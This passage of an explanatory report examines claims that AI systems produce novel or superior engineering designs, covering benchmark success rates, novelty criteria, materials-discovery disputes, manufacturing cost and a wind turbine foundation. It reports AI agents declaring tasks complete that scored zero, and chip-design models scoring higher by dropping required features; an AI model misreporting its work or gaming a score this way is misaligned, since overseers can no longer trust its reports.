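Outsiders also can't check whether the comparison core is an efficient example of its type. Architect Labs says it can't name the core for legal reasons, and describes it only as a "silicon-proven" design that runs instructions in order, up to two at a time. The core occupies 0.895 mm², compared with 0.792 mm² for the Frostbite cluster, so Frostbite didn't win by using more silicon. Architect Labs hasn't yet published a comparison with a processor that reorders instructions to find work that can run in parallel, as many faster processors do. It says it will, and also plans to test larger Frostbite configurations against multicore versions of the same core.

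All of these figures come from the company's own tests. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so even the 3.83 is a simulated advantage, and the design it was measured against is unknown.

### Success rates over whole task sets

Showcase examples can make AI systems look much more reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues' paper includes a picture of 75 mechanisms designed by AI agents, with at least one for each of the 46 FunCADBench tasks. Only 38 of them passed the full evaluation, according to the caption, but someone who saw only the picture might conclude that AI can handle every task.

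A success rate over a whole task set is much harder to misread. Two other groups published large sets of engineering tasks in autumn 2026. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,301 tasks involving 26 engineering programs, from mechanical drawing to circuit layout. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks for FreeCAD, a free program for designing mechanical parts.

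| Task set | Tasks tested | Best AI result | What counted as success | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngiWorld | 306 of 1,301 | 44.7 out of 100 (Claude Opus 5) | Meeting every requirement, with partial credit for feasible designs in optimisation tasks | None |
| CADWorld | 200 | 17.5% (GPT-5.4) | Saving a file that passes every check | 87.0%, from one expert pass |
| FunCADBench | 46 | 32 of 46, or 70% (Fable 5.1) | Passing every functional and geometric check in simulation | None |

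Gao and colleagues tested only some of their tasks to save money. They divided nearly all of the tasks into 72 groups by software, task type and interface, and drew four or five at random from each group rather than choosing tasks after seeing the results. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks. On tasks that required several programs in sequence, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded.

An AI system's own report of success is a poor substitute for these checks. On EngiWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on 162 tasks it had declared complete, more than half of those it attempted. On CADWorld, GPT-5.4 finished 62.5% of the tasks but got only 17.5% of all tasks right. A developer who counted finished tasks as successes would report more than three times the true success rate.

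#### What the scores measure

Low scores on these task sets don't always mean poor designs. Ten of EngiWorld's tasks come in two versions. One requires the agent to use four programs in a set order and submit 18 files, while the other accepts any method and checks only the final design. Gao and colleagues ran both versions of four of these tasks. All 28 runs of the first version failed, but 13 of 28 runs of the second passed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a 478-byte log file when the minimum was 500 bytes, but it passed the version that checked only the design.

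CADWorld mostly tests whether an agent can operate FreeCAD with a mouse and keyboard. The instructions specify what to make, so an agent has little room to improve on an expert's design. Dong and colleagues describe the human result as a reference and "not a controlled human-subject study". The gap between 17.5% and 87.0% is too large to be due to an unusually good expert, but the tested models were out of date by autumn 2026. The newer models on EngiWorld might do considerably better.

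FunCADBench is closer to real design work because the models choose how each mechanism works. Their success depended heavily on the help they received. GPT-6 Astra completed only 1 task when given just the requirements, 8 when it also had a simulator, and 22 when Zhang and colleagues gave it a system that tested every required function and explained the failures. Even Fable 5.1, the best model, completed only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks.

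Small differences between models aren't very informative either. Grok completed 19 tasks in the main comparison, but only 15 to 18 in each of the eight later rounds. Astra's three-task lead over Grok in that main comparison could therefore be partly luck.

None of the three sets can establish that AI designs are better than expert ones. EngiWorld comes closest, because some of its tasks ask for an improvement on an initial design, such as a lighter part. But Gao and colleagues give full marks to any feasible design that matches a reference solution, so a design that greatly exceeded the reference would get the same score as one that equalled it. Other optimisation tasks give credit without requiring any improvement. On one of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.804 for a curved surface, less than the 0.880 that the unmodified starting surface would have scored.

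An AI system could fail at most engineering tasks and still beat every expert at a few, particularly if a specialised team spent months preparing it for those few. But overall success rates are a better guide than showcased successes to whether AI will succeed at the next task.

### Whether one excellent design is enough

A manufacturer needs only one design for each product, so it may not care how many others failed. In the bracket example, the manufacturer should build the 734 g bracket, even though an equally good designer could have matched it with ten attempts. If ten AI attempts cost less than one expert attempt, the AI system also has an economic advantage.

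The strength of this argument depends on how much it costs to find the good design. If each attempt costs d to design and c to check, and independently works with probability p, a working design costs (d + c)/p on average.

Suppose an AI attempt costs $20 and works 10% of the time, while an expert attempt costs $10,000 and works 80% of the time. The working designs are equally good. If a reliable check costs $1, a working design costs $210 from the AI and about $12,500 from the expert, so the AI's failures hardly matter. But if every check requires a $20,000 prototype, a working design costs about $200,000 from the AI and $37,500 from the expert. The expert becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $1,400.

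Digital circuits are often easy to test. Software can check rewritten circuits, as it did for OpenAI's model, and ArchAgent v2 could test thousands of prefetchers in a simulator. Frostbite's agents used a model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster than a simulation of the full circuit. Its power estimates were initially wrong by up to almost 250%, but the agents adjusted the model until it agreed with the circuit design to within 5%. That made it good for rejecting bad ideas, although it might still not match a manufactured chip.

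An inexpensive check, such as simulation, is often not reliable enough to be the final test of a physical machine. About a third of the RoboBuilder designs that passed in simulation failed when built. This was acceptable because the robots were small and took less than two hours to build on average. The same failure rate would be far more expensive for jet engines, and a failed test of a medical implant could also injure someone.

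The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working. That is too optimistic when an AI system lacks an ability the task requires. Grok failed eight times in a row on 22 FunCADBench tasks, and a manufacturer would have paid for eight checks on each of them without getting a usable design.

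## Deciding whether a design is new

Developers often describe an AI-generated design as both new and better. The two claims need different evidence, and "new" has at least four meanings, some much easier to satisfy than others.

### Four meanings of "new"

Suppose an AI system designs a bracket whose ribs branch like a tree. The bracket is new to the system if its training data contained nothing like it and nobody suggested it. A developer can easily show this for a program that starts from random shapes, but it is nearly impossible to show for a language model trained on much of the internet, because the training data may include an old magazine article about branching ribs.

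Software can check thousands of designs for matches in a database, but whether it finds a match depends on what the database contains and on how much two designs must differ to count as different. If a bracket with a 5.0 mm rib and an otherwise identical one with a 5.1 mm rib count as different, almost every design will count as new.

A bracket is new to practitioners if the engineers who work on such parts have never seen one like it. Checking this requires asking experts in the field and searching papers, patents and products. Even then, a company may already have the same design in its private files.

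Patent law sets a stricter standard. Roughly, an invention is novel if no single earlier public source discloses all of its features, and it must also be non-obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If one catalogue shows a bracket's branching ribs and another shows its bolt pattern, but no source shows both, the bracket is novel. An examiner could still reject it because any competent engineer would have thought of combining them. An invention must also be useful, but it doesn't have to be better than existing products.

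A design can be new to the program that generated it but already known to people. For example, a program that was given no examples of wheels may still produce one.

### New designs that are worse and old ones that are best

New designs are often worse than familiar ones. A chip block with hundreds of macros has far more possible layouts than engineers could try, so almost every layout AlphaChip produces is new, but its layouts of BlackParrot had about four times the total negative slack of human engineers' layouts.

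A design can be better than all earlier ones and still be barely new. It must differ from each of them in some way, but a tenth of a millimetre can be enough. For example, the best bracket for a specification may be a shape from a forty-year-old catalogue with slightly thinner walls.

RoboBuilder, a study in which AI agents designed small robots to cross obstacles, gives no reason to expect unusual designs to be better. Of the agents' 120 final designs, Nehme and colleagues count 87 that drove on wheels, and these passed 79% of their tasks in simulation. The 25 that used legs, rotors or arms passed 44%. The comparison isn't fair, because the agents tended to use the unusual mechanisms on obstacles that required them.

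Novelty matters more for deciding who deserves credit than for judging how well a design performs. If an AI system's 700 g bracket copies one in its training data, the bracket is just as light, but the person who first drew it did the design work. A system that only retrieves good designs could still be very useful to a firm that didn't know about them, but it could not surpass the best design people had already published.

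### Koza's criteria for human-competitive results

The best-known attempt to define when a machine's result rivals a person's comes from John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, in which software evolves programs by mutation and selection. Genetic Programming Inc.'s *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* traces eight criteria to books that Koza and his co-authors published in 1999 and 2003. They wanted their field to move beyond toy problems, and they held that a result must earn the rating regardless of whether a machine produced it.

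Since 2004, an annual competition called the Humies has awarded prizes to human-competitive results from evolutionary computation. In 2026, the organisers replaced its eight criteria with four, and the *Call For Entries* for 2027 requires a result to meet only one of them.

| Current criterion | What it tests | How a result can meet it without being superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| A. It would qualify today as a patentable new invention | Novelty and inventiveness | It works less well than existing products |
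| B. A peer-reviewed journal has published it as a new scientific result | Novelty | Nobody compared it with an expert's design |
| C. It is better than the most recent human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty | Performance | It covers one problem, perhaps with far more computation than people had |
| D. It wins a regulated competition that involves people or programs they wrote | Performance | The best experts didn't enter, or the system wins only that contest |

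The old criteria, which Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page still lists, were easier to meet. Five of the eight compared a result's performance with human work, but all five allowed a result that only equalled that work or, in a competition, "holds its own". Two of the five could be met by matching something considered an achievement when it first appeared, however long ago. Another criterion could be met by reinventing something already patented. One required only that the result solve a problem of indisputable difficulty, and involved no comparison with human work. A result called "human-competitive" before 2026 may therefore have only matched experts of an earlier generation.

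The current criteria C and D are much closer to a test of superiority, since a tie no longer counts. The Humies also apply an "arms length" standard, under which a result can't be measured against the opinion of the author, the author's institution or close associates. This would rule out some of the weak baselines that developers choose. For instance, Kim and colleagues' jumping robot beat only its makers' first version, so that comparison wouldn't satisfy criterion C.

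ArchAgent's cache policy has a much stronger case, because it narrowly beat the latest in a series of improving human policies. That would meet the wording of criterion C if judges accepted that the problem was hard enough. Meeting a criterion still doesn't show that a design is superhuman, because none of the four criteria requires a matched budget or wins across many tasks.

Readers can't tell from a prize alone which kind of test an entry passed, because the list of winners doesn't include the criterion behind each award. For example, one of the 2024 bronze awards went to a method for macro placement, the task that AlphaChip performs. A reader would have to check the entry form to learn whether the entrants claimed better layouts, a new method or both.

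### RoboBuilder's distance score

Judges can't examine thousands of robots one by one, so Nehme and colleagues measured novelty with a formula. They described each robot by features of how it works, including its mass, wheels, gearing, speed, points of contact with the ground and the angle at which it tips over. Each robot then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and robots that work in similar ways lie close together. The novelty of a robot x is:

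novelty(x) = (average distance from x to the five nearest reference designs) / (usual distance between neighbouring reference designs)

A typical reference design scores about 1. The agents' designs scored between 8.1 (Sonnet 5.5) and 9.3 (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), so they were about eight or nine times as far from the reference designs as the reference designs were from one another.

Random search and a genetic algorithm assembled all 6,489 reference robots from the same stock of parts, with no human designs among them. A score of 9 therefore means that the agents' robots work very differently from these reference robots, which were mostly vehicles with wheels or tracks that failed to cross anything. Robots designed by an experienced hobbyist might well score 9 too.

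The choice of reference designs has a large effect on novelty scores. Nehme and colleagues also compared the agents' robots with designs from searches that only varied the settings of a simple example car with 27 parts. The scores were between 15.4 and 19.6, roughly twice as high. Part of the increase may come from dividing by the distance between reference designs, which is small for variations on one car. A robot 10 units from its nearest reference designs scores 5 when those designs are 2 units apart and 10 when they are 1 unit apart.

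A score based on appearance was even less informative. Nehme and colleagues used an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the robots, and counted a robot as new if it was further from the example-car designs than 95% of those designs were from their nearest neighbours. Between 98% and 100% of each agent's designs passed, so the test couldn't separate an ingenious mechanism from an ordinary truck that happened not to look like the example.

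Nehme and colleagues write that the agents "invent" mechanisms such as whegs, cable cars and walkers, but they add that these are mechanisms their own searches didn't find. Roboticists have built whegs, which are wheels with legs in place of a rim, since the early 2000s, and cable cars are much older. The agents' training data described such machines, while the searches had no such information, and the researchers think this built-in engineering knowledge was probably the agents' main advantage. Choosing a cable car to cross a rope is good engineering, but it is an invention only by comparison with a random search.

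A better reference set would include robots that people designed for the same obstacles with the same parts. The researchers could then compute the distance between each person's robots and the other people's, and check whether the agents' distances were larger. Someone would still have to look at the most distant robots, because a robot can also score high by carrying a pointless load or tipping over at an odd angle. Nehme and colleagues partly guarded against this by scoring only agent designs that had passed at least one simulation.

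### What Frostbite's agents discovered

According to Downing, Architect Labs says that its AI systems "discovered" the architecture of its Frostbite processor, starting with "zero architectural priors". The agents read research papers and benchmarks, built models in Python and chose one concept to develop. They therefore had human ideas to start from, though "zero architectural priors" could still mean that nobody told them which architecture to use.

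The concept they chose, the interaction net, is over thirty years old. Taelin, who develops software that runs such nets, credits it to a 1990 paper by Yves Lafont. Frostbite turns programs into interaction nets. Each node in a net has exactly one principal port, and two nodes joined at their principal ports form an active pair, which a fixed rule replaces with new nodes. A node can therefore belong to only one active pair at a time, so a computer can rewrite many pairs at once without conflicts.

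People had also been exploiting this parallelism for years. *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) explains that some nets have hundreds of thousands of active pairs at once while others are inherently sequential, much like the pattern in Frostbite's uneven results. Taelin reports that his software ran about 13 times as fast with 16 threads as with one, and faster still on a graphics processor.

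The agents were not the first to think of building a processor for interaction nets, as opposed to running them on ordinary processors. In a blog post that was online by April 2025, the developer nilscrm proposed a computer architecture based on interaction nets. Like Frostbite, it would keep values close to where the program uses them, share growing computations with neighbouring cores and do without out-of-order execution. According to F4 Fund, an investor, a startup called Tendrils Compute is designing a general-purpose architecture of the same kind, with thousands of cores. Tendrils is also developing Vine, the language of Frostbite's programs, which InfoQ (2025) covered in March of that year. *Extending CPU-less parallel execution of lambda calculus in digital logic with lists* (2026) builds on a related design that turns a program into a graph of small circuits, which pass messages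 to one another without a CPU.

#### Work that idle tiles take from their neighbours

Architect Labs also highlights a behaviour that it says "was never specified by any human". An idle Frostbite tile can take spare work from a neighbour. According to Hardwareluxx, when a loop splits into several tasks, the tile saves its place and queues the tasks, and free neighbours collect them over the on-chip network. A counter tracks the finished tasks and starts the next part of the program when the last one is done.

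Computer scientists call this technique "work stealing". They have used it since the 1980s, and in 1994 Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved that it can keep parallel processors busy with little overhead. It is now standard in software for multicore computers and appears in textbooks, so language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it.

Architect Labs' phrase "never specified by any human" suggests that its agents invented work stealing, but people had come up with it decades earlier. The statement may still be literally true if no one at the company asked for work stealing and the agents added it because it improved the design. That would be good evidence that the agents can recognise when a known technique fits a new problem, which is a large part of what engineers do.

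#### What may still be new

A new combination of old ideas can be an invention, and most patents are for combinations. The agents produced an instruction set, a compiler, 31 hardware blocks and a physical layout that work together, at least in simulation. Some of those blocks may contain circuits that nobody has designed before. Architect Labs plans to release the circuit code and the instruction set, which would let outside architects check. A list of the papers the agents read would also help architects see how much of the design was already in those papers.

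Relying on an old idea doesn't count against Frostbite's performance. Alden (2025), in *Two new graph-based functional programming languages*, recalls that in the 1990s some people expected parallel machines that compute by rewriting graphs to make functional programming languages much faster than conventional ones. That mostly didn't happen. If the agents have made a neglected approach work in an efficient chip, that would arguably be a bigger achievement than a completely original architecture that performed badly. But nilscrm warned that such hardware would probably perform worse than conventional processors in most applications at first, because tens of thousands of engineers have spent decades improving those. However original Frostbite's design is, only comparisons with good conventional processors can show whether it performs better.

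### New materials that chemists already knew

The most public mistakes in claiming novelty have been in materials science, where AI systems propose thousands of new crystals. Three cases from 2023 to early 2025 are too old to show what AI can do now, but the same mistakes could easily recur in other kinds of hardware.

#### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Their system, GNoME, proposed changes to known crystals, and a neural network predicted which results would be stable, meaning they wouldn't tend to break down into other known compounds. The researchers then checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations and reported 2.2 million new structures, about 381,000 of which remained stable when compared with all the others. They called this "an order-of-magnitude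 expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were trivial adaptations of known materials, for example with one element swapped for a similar one. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" before anyone had shown it to be useful. But they found the proposed compositions credible overall and thought the underlying approach was sound.

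Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all of the paper's claims and that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The paper gives the number as 736, about one in 500 of the stable predictions. These matches are good evidence that GNoME's predictions are realistic, but weaker evidence of discovery, because other people made those compounds without GNoME's help.

Much of the dispute is about what "new" means. GNoME's crystals were absent from the databases its developers searched, and Cheetham and Seshadri don't show otherwise for most of them. They object that a chemist would find few of the crystals surprising. Both sides can be right, but a reader who hears of an order-of-magnitude expansion in known materials will probably assume the stronger meaning, that the crystals would surprise a chemist.

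#### A-Lab's products

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made compounds by mixing and heating powders, then used machine learning to help identify the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

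Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues reviewed 43 of its products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also found that the predictions wrongly gave every element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. A database search had missed them because the predicted, ordered versions looked like different compounds.

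Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the laboratory's software had, but he defended the main result, that an autonomous laboratory could make most of its targets. In 2026, *Nature* published a correction that changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials" and put the count at 36 compounds from 57 targets. The reported success rate fell only from 71% to 63%. A-Lab's ability to carry out syntheses did not depend on whether the products were new, and the paper might have attracted much less criticism if it had claimed only that ability.

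#### MatterGen's one synthesised compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, described by Zeni and colleagues in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), generates crystals to match properties a user requests, such as a high bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. To test it, the researchers requested a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the proposed compounds, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals.

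Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that the sample was a disordered compound that chemists first reported in 1972. He also found that compound in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the compound wasn't new in any of the four senses. Microsoft's researchers had reported that tantalum and chromium were mixed in the sample, unlike in the predicted structure, but they presented the compound as novel.

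The measurement is still useful evidence about MatterGen's predictions, even if the compound is old. MatterGen proposed the compound for a target stiffness, and the real sample came within 16% of that target. But one sample is very little evidence, and a system may predict properties more accurately for compounds it has already seen. The compound also wasn't a superior material, since ordinary steel has a bulk modulus of about 160 gigapascals.

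## Manufacturing cost and other omitted requirements

A new design can score well and still be a poor choice to manufacture, because the score covers only the requirements that someone has quantified. A design can score higher by neglecting the requirements that were left out.

A search also tends to remove whatever doesn't improve the score. Most products contain some material that does nothing for the main objective, like the rib that the human designers added to their bracket in case a technician leaned on the machine. If the score penalizes the rib's weight but doesn't account for the load from a leaning technician, removing the rib always looks like an improvement.

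Many of the requirements that designers leave out matter only once the design is finished. A printed bracket may need machining afterwards if it has tight tolerances, meaning that it works only if its dimensions are nearly exact. A branching rib may leave no room for a spanner during assembly. Inspectors may need an X-ray scanner to find cracks inside a lattice. If one bracket replaces eight bolted pieces, a mechanic can no longer repair it by changing only the broken piece. Regulators may not have certified the alloy for aircraft, and there may be only one supplier. A process that suits a hundred brackets may be impractical for a hundred thousand.

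### What one copy costs

A simple formula covers most of the cost of making a part:

unit cost = (material + machine time + labour) / (1 − scrap rate) + tooling / volume

The scrap rate is the share of copies that fail inspection, so dividing by (1 − scrap rate) spreads the cost of the failed copies over the good ones. Tooling is the moulds, dies and other equipment that the manufacturer buys once for this part. Volume is the number of good copies.

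Suppose an AI system designs a 700 g bracket that only a metal printer can make, while the human design is a 1,000 g casting. The prices below are invented.

| | Printed, 700 g | Cast, 1,000 g |
|---|---|---|
| Material | $48 | $6 |
| Machine time | $240 (8 hours at $30) | $4 |
| Labour | $54 | $8 |
| Scrap rate | 5% | 10% |
| Cost per good copy, before tooling | $360 | $20 |
| Tooling | none | $60,000 |
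| **Unit cost at 100 copies** | **$360** | **$620** |
| **Unit cost at 100,000 copies** | **$360** | **$20.60** |

The printed bracket is lighter than the cast one, and in a run of 100 it is also cheaper. The cast bracket is cheaper in runs of 177 or more. In a run of 100,000, the printed bracket costs over 17 times as much as the cast one, because the mould adds only 60 cents to the cost of each casting.

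The printed bracket would also lose its cost advantage at 100 copies if a regulator required $50,000 of extra tests on printed parts. The tests would add $500 to the cost of each copy, and printing would be cheaper only for runs of fewer than 30.

Manufacturers face the same trade-off. FlightGlobal reported in 2016 that Airbus was considering printing a titanium fuel pipe for a military transport aircraft. Casting the pipe would have cost €400,000, while a printer cost €500,000. Airbus expected printing to halve the cost without making the pipe lighter.

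### What the missing weight is worth

In a run of 100,000, each printed bracket costs $339.40 more than a cast one and weighs 0.3 kg less. The printed bracket is therefore the better choice only if saving a kilogram is worth more than about $1,130.

The lighter bracket might be worth its extra cost in an aircraft. According to Autodesk's *Reimagining the future of air travel*, each kilogram removed from an airliner saves 106 kg of fuel a year. If fuel costs $1 per kilogram, the bracket saves $31.80 a year, or $795 over 25 years, which is more than twice its extra cost. But the airline pays for the bracket now and gets the savings later. If it discounts future savings by 8% a year, they are worth about $339 today, almost exactly the extra cost.

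The weight saved is worth very little in a car. Suppose that removing 100 kg from a car saves 0.3 litres of petrol per 100 km. Over 200,000 km, the lighter bracket would save 1.8 litres, worth less than $3. An electric car might also be able to use a very slightly smaller battery, but that would save far less than $339.

The same 30% reduction in weight can therefore be worth its cost to an airline and far too expensive for a carmaker. A claim that gives only the percentage omits what a buyer most needs to know, which is whether the reduction is worth its cost to them.

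### What became of three well-known designs

Generative design software proposes many shapes to fit the goals and limits that engineers set. Companies and agencies have used it for years, so some of its best-known results are old enough to check.

| Design | Human baseline | Manufacturing process | Made in quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus cabin partition | Airbus's existing partition, of machined aluminium | Metal printing, later casting | Apparently not |
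| General Motors seat bracket | The company's previous bracket, of eight welded pieces | Metal printing | Apparently not |
| NASA telescope bracket | Designs by two expert engineers for the same specification | Milling and metal printing | No, the bracket was for a single telescope |

#### The Airbus partition

Airbus's bionic partition separates the passengers from the galley in an A320 and supports a folding seat for flight attendants. Airbus (2016) announced that it weighed 45% (30 kg) less than current designs. Nagy's *Bionic Partition* describes the model used to design it, which had 50 adjustable inputs, two constraints from stress simulations and two objectives calculated from the partition's geometry. Manufacturing cost was apparently not one of the objectives.

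The printed partition would probably have cost more than the machined one. FlightGlobal reported that a printer took 900 hours to make its more than 100 pieces, and that Airbus thought printing would make business sense at 200 hours. At the $30 an hour assumed above, 900 hours of machine time costs $27,000. Autodesk estimated that each partition would save 3,180 kg of fuel a year, so at $1 per kilogram the savings would take more than eight years to cover the machine time alone. At 200 hours, they would take less than two. At 900 hours each, a printer running day and night could make fewer than ten partitions a year, so supplying one each for 500 aircraft a year would take more than 50 printers.

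Autodesk had said that the partition could be flying in A320s by 2018. Instead, Autodesk and Airbus gave up on printing it in metal. Industry EMEA's *Autodesk and Airbus Demonstrate the Impact of Generative Design* reports that they used the software to design a second version for casting, with a mould printed in plastic and an alloy already qualified for flight. They said it was as light and strong as the original and considerably cheaper, although they hadn't yet finished the first prototype. Autodesk's *The Airbus Generative Design Journey* (2020) confirms that Airbus could make the part this way, but neither company seems to have announced that the cast version entered service. Autodesk Research's *Bionic Partition* page still describes the original as undergoing crash tests.

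It is hard to tell how much of the 45% came from the software. The first version combined a new shape, a new high-strength alloy and a new manufacturing process. If the second version really was as light in a different alloy, the shape probably accounts for most of the saving. But the baseline was Airbus's existing partition, and there is no public comparison with a team of engineers trying to make the lightest partition they could.

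Airbus does print other parts in series, and has started to fit large printed titanium parts to the A350 (Airbus, 2026). The printer produces a shape close to the final one, and a machine then trims it. The main benefits are less wasted titanium and no need for forging tools, which can take up to two years to make. These savings in cost and waiting time make the parts worth printing even if their shape is ordinary.

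However, a lighter part can also be cheaper. *Overcoming the challenges of large-scale 3D production of aircraft parts*, an article promoting an interview with the printer company EOS, describes printed door-latch shafts for the A350 that are 45% lighter than the originals and cheaper to make. EOS has an interest in making this claim, but a part that was expensive to machine could plausibly be cheaper to print.

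#### The General Motors seat bracket

In 2018, General Motors (GM) announced its bracket, which anchors seats and seat belts. Additive Manufacturing's *Why GM's Electric Future Is Also an Additive Future* reports that the bracket was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. The original is a weak baseline for judging design ability because a bracket for mass-market cars has to be cheap. GM's director of additive manufacturing, Kevin Quinn, said that engineers would traditionally adjust the last model's bracket, try two or three versions and perhaps save 5% of the weight.

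In Autodesk's *Driving a lighter, more efficient future of automotive part design*, Quinn also explains that replacing eight pieces with one removes the cost of buying the eight from several suppliers and joining them. A comparison of weights would leave out this advantage, so omitted requirements can count in favour of an AI-generated design as well as against it.

The software produced more than 150 versions, and GM didn't choose the lightest. Its engineers also considered appearance, ease of manufacture and simulation results. Mike Grau, an Autodesk engineer who worked at GM, said that lightweight lattices were very hard to test in crash simulations, and that cars must meet many more kinds of load requirement than aircraft. The version they chose was a proof of concept, which the companies expected to appear in racing cars first.

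The seat-belt bracket seems never to have reached ordinary cars. In 2025, General Motors' *Cadillac showcases 3D-printed precision with CELESTIQ* described a seat-belt guide in a luxury car as the company's "first 3D printed metal safety component". Such a bracket would surely count as a safety component, so GM presumably hadn't put a printed one into production before then.

GM's use of printing since then is consistent with the unit-cost formula. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that GM now prints production parts for low-volume vehicles. Gardner Business Media's *Cadillac Blackwing Models Are First GM Cars Using Additive Manufacturing* notes that the printed parts in one GM sports car might not have been cost-effective at the production volume of a standard model.

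#### NASA's evolved structures

NASA calls spacecraft parts designed with generative software "evolved structures". McClelland's telescope bracket, a well-documented example, had a better human baseline than either company's part because two expert engineers worked to the same specification.

But NASA rarely needs more than a few copies of anything. A science mission can accept a part that takes days of machine time, because tooling costs would be spread over so few copies and every kilogram is expensive to launch. The bracket is therefore good evidence that generative design can be useful for one-off hardware, but almost no evidence about products that factories make by the thousand.

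### A wind turbine foundation approved in principle

A more recent claim, from August 2026, concerns a far larger object, the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run a series of conventional engineering programs. One program removed lightly loaded material from a starting shape. Others enlarged the result to suit the turbine, chose the diameters and wall thicknesses of its tubes, and simulated its behaviour in wind and waves. When a step failed, the system adjusted the settings and tried again.

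The baseline was TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI system's foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per MW, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278. The whole foundation needs 5,110 tonnes instead of 5,560.

This human design is a much stronger baseline than an old seat bracket. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, so the researchers had good information about the design. Still, the human team may not have been trying to use as little steel as possible. The national target was 300 tonnes per MW, and once the team was comfortably below it, they may have worked on other things.

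#### The estimated cost saving

Yu and colleagues also report that the cost fell by 8.1%, from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197 per kilowatt. This matches the percentage reduction in steel weight to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Most likely, someone multiplied TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the steel weights, which would be reasonable only if every cost were proportional to the amount of steel.

The total saving would be about ¥32 million for 450 tonnes of steel, or ¥71,000 per tonne. Steel normally costs far less, even after cutting, welding and painting. If finished steelwork cost ¥15,000 per tonne, the saving on the foundation would be ¥6.75 million, or only 1.7% of the total cost. The 8.1% reduction in steel may be real, but the cost figure adds little evidence.

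#### What the approval covers

The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, approved the design in principle, meaning that it found the concept feasible and consistent with the relevant rules. This approval doesn't cover the detailed design, and nobody has built the foundation.

The society's experts sent three rounds of questions, the first about the overall design and its stability, the second about strength and fatigue, and the third about the moorings and extreme conditions. Yu and colleagues replied with further analyses and design revisions. The approved foundation therefore benefited from expert criticism as well as from the AI system, and it is unclear how much the revisions changed it. The experts' involvement weakens the claim that the design process was fully automatic, but it is no reason to dismiss the result, because human designs go through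 the same kind of review.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system accounted for fabrication limits only approximately, through written instructions to the language model, and that it didn't produce plans for welding, inspecting the welds or lifting the sections in a shipyard. Engineers often have to add steel for such purposes. If they added 5% to the AI system's foundation and nothing to TuQiang's, the reduction would fall from 8.1% to 3.5%.

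### Robots with too many pieces

RoboBuilder's agents also didn't account for the work of building their designs, and in this case the researchers had to build them. Nehme and colleagues counted 114 pieces in the median robot that passed in simulation. A passing robot typically had 2.6 times as many pieces as the one that did the same task with the fewest. About 25% of the pieces, such as pins and bushes, only joined other pieces together.

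At the measured rate of 43 seconds per piece, the median robot took about 80 minutes to assemble. A design with 2.6 times fewer pieces would have taken about half an hour. Using their own rules, the researchers estimated that only 22% of the pieces in a typical robot were necessary. In 20 places, a piece the builder had already fitted blocked another from being added.

Nehme and colleagues' explanation is that no task rewarded easy assembly. The agents' training data presumably covered design for assembly, a standard subject in engineering textbooks, but the agents had no reason to use that knowledge here. Without a human baseline, though, nobody knows whether hobbyists given the same parts and instructions would have built simpler robots.

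The extra pieces may also have made the robots less reliable. About a third of the robots that passed in simulation failed on the real course. If you picked one robot that succeeded and one that failed at random, the successful one would have fewer pieces about two-thirds of the time. But harder obstacles may need bigger machines, so the extra pieces may not have caused the failures.

### Faster processors that do less

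Tests of chip designs can omit features that users need. When OpenAI tested its models on two small open-source processor cores, it scored each design by throughput, the number of instructions completed per second. It measured the design's average instructions per clock cycle on programs hidden from the models, then multiplied that by its estimated maximum clock speed. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs or covered more than 16 times the original core's area.

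The hidden programs were a sensible precaution against tuning. But a limit of 16 times the area is very generous, particularly for PicoRV32. A new core three times as fast and ten times as large would get a high score despite being useless to most people who choose PicoRV32. PicoRV32's designers were aiming for a compact core, not a fast one, so beating it on speed is weak evidence of outperforming them.

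The models did better when they worked from written requirements, and OpenAI thinks this may be partly because they could then leave out features such as performance counters and additional instructions. Performance counters record what a processor is doing, and programmers use them to find out why software runs slowly. Leaving them out saves circuitry without hurting results on the test programs. Leaving out instructions is worse, because software that uses them will no longer run properly.

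OpenAI suggests requiring the omitted features, setting a tighter area limit and checking the timing after software has laid out the physical circuit. All three corrections seem practical. The same loophole didn't affect OpenAI's work on AMD's chips, where the model had to preserve each block's behaviour.

### Adding the missing costs to the score

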